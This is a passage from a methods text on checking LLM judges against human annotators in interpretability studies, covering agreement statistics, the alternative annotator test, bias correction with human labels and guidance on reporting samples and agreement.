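The 97.3% match in the study by Jin and colleagues is the most impressive figure in the table, but its meaning depends on what share of the texts activated the latents. If 2% did, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time, and a match of 97.3% would give a kappa of just 0.31, assuming that people and judge said "yes" equally often.

Prevalence probably isn't the explanation. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, the latent responds to words for round things, and 6 of the 15 texts contain one. If that share is typical, kappa would be about 0.94. The paper should still have given the number of "yes" answers.

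The correlation compares scores for whole latents, where each score is the share of a latent's 15 predictions that are correct. Scores from the judge's predictions correlated with those from the annotators' at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. Most scores are close to the top of the scale (the judge's averages range from 88% to 92%), so a few mismatches can change the order of the latents even when nearly all predictions match. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.87. The judge may therefore be fine for an average over many latents but unreliable for identifying the least interpretable ones.

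The annotators also wrote their own explanations before predicting, while the judge used explanations from another language model, so their predictions could differ because of the explanations or because of how they were read. To test the judge alone, people would need to predict from the same explanations as the judge.

The recorded activations show how often the judge is right on this task. The study needs people only to test whether a person could use the explanation as well as the judge, and this design does not test that.

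### Errors concentrated in one method or layer

Most of these studies use the judge to compare methods, so the distribution of its errors matters more than their number. Suppose people and a judge label the same 200 descriptions, 50 from each of four methods, and agree on 90% of them. If the judge's 20 errors are spread evenly across the methods, with as many false passes as false failures, the ranking stays the same. If 14 of them are false passes for one method, that method's pass rate rises by 28 points, even though overall agreement is still 90%.

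The validation sample often can't show whether a judge is more lenient with one method's descriptions than another's. Jin and colleagues drew their 30 latents from two of the five methods the judge scored. Lasy and colleagues drew all 25 units from layer 12 of one model, although the judge also scored other layers and a second model. They used the human study to check RouterInterp's descriptions and don't report agreement separately for the baselines. Some baseline descriptions are narrower and others broader, so the judge could be more lenient with one kind than another.

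Lasy and colleagues' score is also sensitive to a small number of errors. For each unit, the judge sees 15 texts with a token that the router sent to the unit and 85 without one. With RouterInterp's descriptions, it correctly accepts about 10 of the 15 and wrongly accepts about 11 of the 85, which gives an F1 score of 0.56. If it wrongly accepted five fewer, F1 would be 0.65. RouterInterp leads the best of the simpler descriptions by about 0.08, so a difference in leniency on five texts in a hundred could produce a similar gap.

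A validation study should therefore include every method and enough layers to cover the range where the judge will be used. It should report false passes and false failures for each method. Khan and colleagues included all four models in their human check but used only ten circuits per model, so a 5% error rate on one model's descriptions would produce half an error on average.

Their scores for all 84 circuits show why this matters:

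| Model behind the agent | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Each judge scored its own model's descriptions 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, while both gave Claude the same score. That could be mild favouritism, but the gap is only four or five circuits. On component explanations, the Gemini judge scored GPT-5.4 higher than the GPT-5.4 judge did, so Khan and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither judge consistently favours its own family.

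### Taking the lower of two scores

Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two judges' scores to guard against favouritism and excessive credit. They argue that accepting a false explanation does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. This is sensible for a strict benchmark, but it changes what the score estimates.

With right-or-wrong labels, the lower score is the share of descriptions that both judges accept. Adding judges lowers this share, even if the descriptions stay the same. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct descriptions, two judges will both accept 81% and three will all accept 73%.

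The rule also penalises a model when the judges disagree about its descriptions. Claude beats GPT-5.4 by 7 points in the table above when the two judges' scores are averaged, but by 12 points when the lower score is used. The judges disagreed on about 14% of GPT-5.4's circuit descriptions and about 4% of Claude's. GPT-5.4's descriptions may be vaguer, in which case a lower score is fair, or the judges may have been noisier on them.

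Khan and colleagues combined the two students' scores in the same way, so the kappa of 0.80 measures agreement between the lower human score and the lower judge score. Kappa between one student and one judge was 0.73 or 0.74 for circuits and 0.63 to 0.78 for components. Anyone using a single judge should expect agreement in those ranges. It is safest to report each judge's score alongside the combined one.

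### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more direct comparison, which tests whether the judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

The researcher leaves out one annotator, A, and compares both A and the judge with everyone else. On each item, whichever matches more of the remaining annotators does better, and equal matches count as a success for both. Let ρ^f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as A, and ρ^h the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against A if the data reject the hypothesis that

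$$\rho^f\le\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. It works like a non-inferiority margin. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

With three annotators and yes/no labels, the judge beats annotator A on items where A disagrees with the judge and both other annotators. A beats the judge on items where the judge disagrees with all three annotators. All other items are ties.

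Suppose three students label 100 heads. Student A is the odd one out on 11 heads and the judge on 7, so ρ^f is 0.93 and ρ^h is 0.89. The mean difference, ρ^h − ρ^f, is −0.04, and its standard error is 0.042. With ε at 0.1, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{-0.04-0.1}{0.042}=-3.3$$

and the judge wins clearly. With ε at 0, t is −0.9 and the judge doesn't win. The choice of ε can therefore decide the result, and researchers should make it before seeing the labels.

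Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, none of them about model components. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. Judges can therefore often pass, but a model that passes on one task still has to be tested again for another.

The test improves on comparing two kappas because it compares the judge and each annotator on the same items and against the same people. However, many ties make it easier to pass. Suppose 97 of 100 heads have a pattern, and a judge answers "pattern" for every head. The judge will disagree with the remaining annotators on the other three heads, and a careful student might disagree with them on two. With ε at 0.1, t is −4.0, so the judge wins the comparison. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which interpretability studies will often need.

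Noisy annotators also make the test easier for the judge to pass. If three annotators and the judge all choose labels by coin toss, none is better than the others, and with 200 items the judge will probably pass at the same ε. Researchers should therefore report agreement between the annotators next to the result. The test also can't detect a blind spot that the judge shares with all the annotators.

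Of the four studies, only the one by Jin and colleagues had enough annotators for a leave-one-out comparison. With two annotators, leaving one out means comparing the judge with a single person's opinion.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Researchers can still use a biased judge by estimating its bias from the human labels and subtracting it. Calderon and colleagues cite several statistical papers on such corrections. The simplest correction requires human labels for only a random subset of components.

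Let f_i be 1 if the judge sees a pattern in head i and 0 if not, and let h_i be the human label. The judge labels all N heads, and people label a random sample S of n. The corrected share is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-f_i)$$

The first part is the judge's overall share, and the second is the average difference between human and judge labels.

Suppose a judge sees a pattern in 70.0% of all 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. People label 138 random heads, with these results:

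| | Judge: pattern | Judge: no pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pattern | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People: no pattern | 21 | 37 | 58 |
| Total | 97 | 41 | 138 |

People and the judge agree on 82% of the 138 heads they both labeled, but in 21 of the 25 disagreements the judge counted a head toward the share and people did not. The judge's share of 70.0% has no sampling error, because it covers every head, but it is probably about 12 points too high. The correction is (4 − 21)/138, or −12.3 points, which gives a corrected share of 57.7%.

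The margin of error now depends on how much the differences between human and judge labels vary:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{h-f}}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here, the variance is 25/138 − (17/138)², or 0.166, which gives a margin of 6.3 points. The 138 human labels alone would give a share of 58.0% with a margin of 7.7 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate about as precise as one from 190 human labels. If people and the judge had disagreed on only seven heads, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

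A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. To prevent this, the researcher can give the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat p_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}h_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}f_i\right)$$

At λ = 1, the estimate equals the corrected share above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. In the example, the best weight is 0.69, which reduces the margin to 5.9 points. If the judge's labels are uncorrelated with the human labels, the best weight is 0.

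The correction adjusts the judge's scores to match what these annotators would have said, so it keeps their mistakes and their strictness. It works only for the set of components that the researcher randomly sampled from. Labels from layer 12 can't correct a judge's scores for layer 20, and labels for latents from two autoencoder methods can't correct the scores for three others. A study that compares methods needs a human-labelled subset for each one, preferably labelled by the same annotators.

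If the judge gives graded scores, the researcher can learn more from the same human effort by using importance sampling to draw more borderline cases, where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

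## How to report the sample and the agreement

Elhelo and Geva published their instructions and sample sizes, but readers of the MAPS paper can't tell how many students judged each head, which one more sentence would have made clear. Gaps like this are common in papers that rely on human judgement, and most are as easy to fill.

### What papers leave out

Most of the evidence on reporting comes from language research, which has used human evaluation for longer. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) covers 165 papers on text generation, with 478 evaluations of qualities such as fluency. Researchers didn't define the quality in 279 of the evaluations, and didn't give the question that evaluators answered in 311. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings across the papers, and "interpretable" could easily have as many.

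The 15 is only a rough count, because Howcroft and colleagues often disagreed about what a paper had measured. When nine of them classified the qualities in a test set of ten papers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, and it was only 0.25 among the five who agreed best. They blamed this partly on missing information in the papers. They published these figures and revised their guidelines after each test, which is a good model for anyone whose first agreement result is poor.

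*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which involved human annotation or validation. About half of the papers with human annotators reported an agreement statistic. Of those, about 11% gave only percentage agreement. For 46% of the labelling datasets, the paper didn't clearly explain how several labels for the same item were combined into one. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values.

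The reviewers chose papers from leading conferences, so they consider their figures optimistic. A single reviewer classified all the papers, checking the work several times, so the review itself has no agreement figure.

Many agreement samples were also small. Among the 91 agreement values that came from only part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items. Klie and colleagues suggest at least 500 items for a margin of 0.05 around a kappa or alpha of 0.8. That is about right for two annotators who use two labels equally often, but if 91% of the labels are "pattern", the same margin requires about 1,800 items.

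The closest evidence for interpretability comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. Its checklist requires key results to have error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, with an explanation of what variability they capture. Not meeting this requirement was the most common failure, at 80%, by majority vote over three runs of the agent.

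The 80% covers 30 pieces of research, but AI agents had produced 20 of them:

| Research checked | Number | Failed the item |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents replicating known results | 10 | 10 |
| AI agents investigating open questions | 10 | 10 |
| Repositories written by people | 10 | 4 |

These results therefore do not show that 80% of interpretability papers leave out uncertainty. The rate for human researchers was 40%, with a Wilson interval from 17% to 69%, which is valid only if the ten repositories were a random sample. The checklist also covers experimental results in general, not just human studies.

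Bai and colleagues checked the agent against three of the paper's authors, with one author judging each piece of research, and report agreement above 80%. They count 67 failures that both the person and the agent found, 20 that only the person found and 51 that only the agent found. They don't report how often both gave a pass. If these counts and the agreement figure cover the same checks, kappa would be between about 0.54 and 0.59 for a total of 400 to 620 checks. Because only one person judged each piece of research, readers can't tell whether two people would have agreed with each other any better than the person and the agent did.

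### The reporting list

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The sampling frame and every exclusion, with counts | The result applies only to this list, and exclusions can change it by tens of points |
| The sampling method, the seed and the code | Others can redraw the sample and see whether the result applies to the whole frame |
| The number of components from each layer | An uneven sample needs weighting |
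| The evidence shown for each component, and the rule for choosing it | Labels based on the strongest activations may not hold for the rest |
| The full instructions, with the exact definition and question | "Interpretable" may mean something else in the next paper |
| Who the annotators were, and whether any were authors | Authors know what result they are hoping for |
| How many people labelled each item, and how many items each person labelled | One opinion per item can't show agreement, and one person may have done most of the work |
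| Whether annotators worked independently | People who confer will agree more |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | A majority rule and a unanimity rule can give very different percentages |
| Any annotators or labels that the researchers dropped | People often drop out or skip items because the items are hard |

A seed reproduces the sample only with the same ordered list of components and the same code, so a paper should provide all three. A seed is also weak evidence that the sample was drawn fairly if the researcher tried 20 seeds and kept the best. Choosing the seed publicly before the study prevents this.

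The instructions and the annotators can matter more than the sample size. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 with a 6.7% error rate has a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. So the two groups probably differed in what they counted as an error or in how carefully they looked, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

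Independent annotation also means working without a model's suggestions. To find the token where a language model's answer went wrong, Tan and colleagues asked four other language models to propose one. People then checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on, and approved more than 86% of them. But an approval rate may be higher than the rate at which people and models would agree if each looked for the token separately.

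Researchers don't need to invent a form for all this. The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a questionnaire for describing a single human evaluation of language systems. Most of it carries over to studies of components. In the current version, Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, ask how the researchers selected items, with simple random and stratified sampling as separate options. They also ask:

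- how many evaluators contributed to the results
- whether the evaluators were domain experts, and whether the researchers already knew any of them
- whether any of the researchers were evaluators themselves
- what training and practice the evaluators received
- what evaluators could see during each judgement
- the exact definition and question, copied word for word

Researchers have to complete the section on definitions and questions once for each quality they measure. MAPS, which asked three questions, would complete it three times.

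Some of the datasheet's fields need changes. The questions about a system's input, output and language make little sense for an attention head and would be better replaced by questions about the model, the type of component and the method used to write the descriptions. The questions about the sample leave out the size of the sampling frame and what the researchers removed from it. The datasheet's count of evaluators also leaves out those whom the researchers later excluded, but a study of components should give the count both with and without them.

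According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), researchers can complete most of the datasheet before a study begins. Belz and Thomson recommend doing this as part of preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and updating the datasheet if something changes.

### What to report about agreement

A paper should give the label counts or a confusion table, the observed agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and an interval. It should also give the coefficient's full name, since "kappa" could refer to several, and any weights or distance between labels used to calculate it.

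Suppose that three annotators each label the same 200 heads:

| Annotators who saw a pattern | Heads |
|---|---|
| All three | 104 |
| Two | 26 |
| One | 22 |
| None | 48 |

The annotators split on 48 heads, and two of the three pairs disagree on each of those. Observed disagreement is therefore (48 × 2/3)/200, or 0.16, and observed agreement is 84%. Of the 600 labels, 386 are "pattern" and 214 are "no pattern", so Krippendorff's alpha is

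$$\alpha=1-\frac{0.16}{2\times 386\times 214/(600\times 599)}=1-\frac{0.16}{0.460}=0.65$$

A component-level bootstrap shows how much this figure depends on which heads were in the sample:

1. Make a table with one row per head and put all of that head's labels in its row. If annotators judged several descriptions of a head, all of those labels go in the same row.
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement. Some heads will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all. If the original sample was stratified, draw the original number of heads from each stratum.
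3. Calculate alpha from the new table, including the disagreement expected by chance.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from about the 250th value to the 9,750th.

For these labels, the interval is about 0.56 to 0.73. Pairs of labels from the same head aren't independent, so drawing the 600 pairs separately, instead of drawing whole heads, would wrongly make the interval about a quarter narrower.

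The bootstrap has no finite population correction, so the interval is slightly too wide when the sample is a large part of the frame. More seriously, the bootstrap treats the three annotators as fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how the results might differ with three other annotators.

When labels are very lopsided, the bootstrap shows how uncertain an agreement coefficient is. Park and colleagues' kappa of 0.59 for ambiguous questions seems to depend on one question out of 60, which every annotator called unambiguous. More than a third of the resamples would omit that question, making kappa about zero or undefined. The interval would run from about −0.02 to 1. A paper should also state how many resamples had an undefined kappa because every label was the same.

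If the annotators discussed their disagreements, the paper should report all of these figures from before and after the discussion. Only the earlier figures show how much agreement the written instructions produce on their own.

### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below describes an invented study that produced the labels above.

> The sampling frame was all 1,600 attention heads of a 40-layer model. A script drew 50 heads at random from each quarter of the layers (the seed, list and code are in the repository). For each head, annotators saw the 30 most salient token mappings, without the layer number or any description. They answered the question "Do at least 20 of these mappings follow one pattern?" Annotator A is an author. B and C are graduate students who had no other role in the paper. All three independently labelled all 200 heads, along with 40 scrambled lists mixed in at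 random. All three saw a pattern in 104 heads, two did in 26, one did in 22, and none did in 48. A majority saw a pattern in 65% of heads (95% interval 59% to 71%, covering the sampling of heads but not of annotators). This share was 38%, 72%, 80% and 70% in the four quarters of the layers, from earliest to latest. Individually, A, B and C saw a pattern in 70%, 66% and 57% of heads. A majority saw a pattern in 3 of the 40 scrambled lists. Observed agreement between pairs was 84%. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels was 0.65 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.73, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of whole heads within each quarter). The annotators then discussed the 48 heads on which they had split. Afterwards, alpha was 0.97 and the majority share was 69%. All other results use the labels from before the discussion.

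A poor version of the same paragraph could read:

> Expert annotators evaluated a random sample of attention heads and found 69% of them interpretable, with almost perfect agreement (κ = 0.97).

It is technically accurate, but both numbers come from after the discussion. Working independently, the annotators reached an alpha of 0.65, which many researchers would consider too low even for tentative conclusions.

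"Expert annotators" leaves out that there were only three, and that one was an author. Readers need to know this because the author, annotator A, was also the most lenient. A had seen a pattern in 36 of the 48 disputed heads, and after the discussion 34 of them counted as having one. A may have had the better arguments, or B and C may have deferred to the person running the study.

"A random sample" omits the sample's size and sampling frame, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The single percentage also obscures the result for the early layers, where a majority of annotators saw a pattern in only 38% of heads. "Interpretable" is too vague, because the annotators only checked whether 20 of the 30 most salient mappings fitted a pattern.

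The full paragraph is about ten times as long. If space is short, details of the evidence and the bootstrap can go in an appendix, but the sample size, the interval, the agreement before discussion and the author's involvement should stay next to the headline figure.

### Releasing each annotator's labels

The counts in the model paragraph are enough to recalculate alpha, but not to compare the annotators. That takes each person's labels:

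| A | B | C | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | 104 |
| Pattern | Pattern | None | 20 |
| Pattern | None | Pattern | 4 |
| None | Pattern | Pattern | 2 |
| Pattern | None | None | 12 |
| None | Pattern | None | 6 |
| None | None | Pattern | 4 |
| None | None | None | 48 |

Readers can calculate from this table that Cohen's kappa is 0.72 for A and B, 0.64 for B and C, and 0.60 for A and C. Much of the disagreement comes from C being stricter. For 20 of the 48 disputed heads, C was the only annotator who didn't see a pattern.

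A reader who doesn't trust an author's labels can leave them out and use only B's and C's. B and C both saw a pattern in 106 heads, or 53%, and agreed on 83% of all heads. Readers can also try other rules for combining the labels. Requiring all three annotators to see a pattern gives 52%, and requiring only one gives 76%. The paper's 65% is a reasonable figure between these two, but it depends on the rule used.

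If the released file also lists each head and its layer, readers can reweight the layers, run the bootstrap themselves or calculate a coefficient that the researchers didn't report. They can also have new annotators label the same heads and measure agreement between the two groups, or test whether a new LLM judge could replace one of the original annotators.

None of this is possible with only the majority labels. Klie and colleagues wanted to calculate intervals for the agreement values they had collected, but couldn't easily do so without the original labels. They recommend publishing each annotator's labels alongside the final ones.

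The file should have one row per label, with codes for the component, the item and the annotator. It should mark which items were controls and whether each label was given before or after any discussion. Skipped items need their own rows so that readers can see who skipped what.

Replacing names with codes gives annotators some protection from being judged publicly on their mistakes, but in a lab with five graduate students, a timestamp or a typed comment may be enough to identify someone. Researchers should leave out details that the analysis doesn't need and ask annotators for consent to publish before labelling starts. If the file marks which annotator was an author, that person may be easy to identify and should know this before agreeing to take part.
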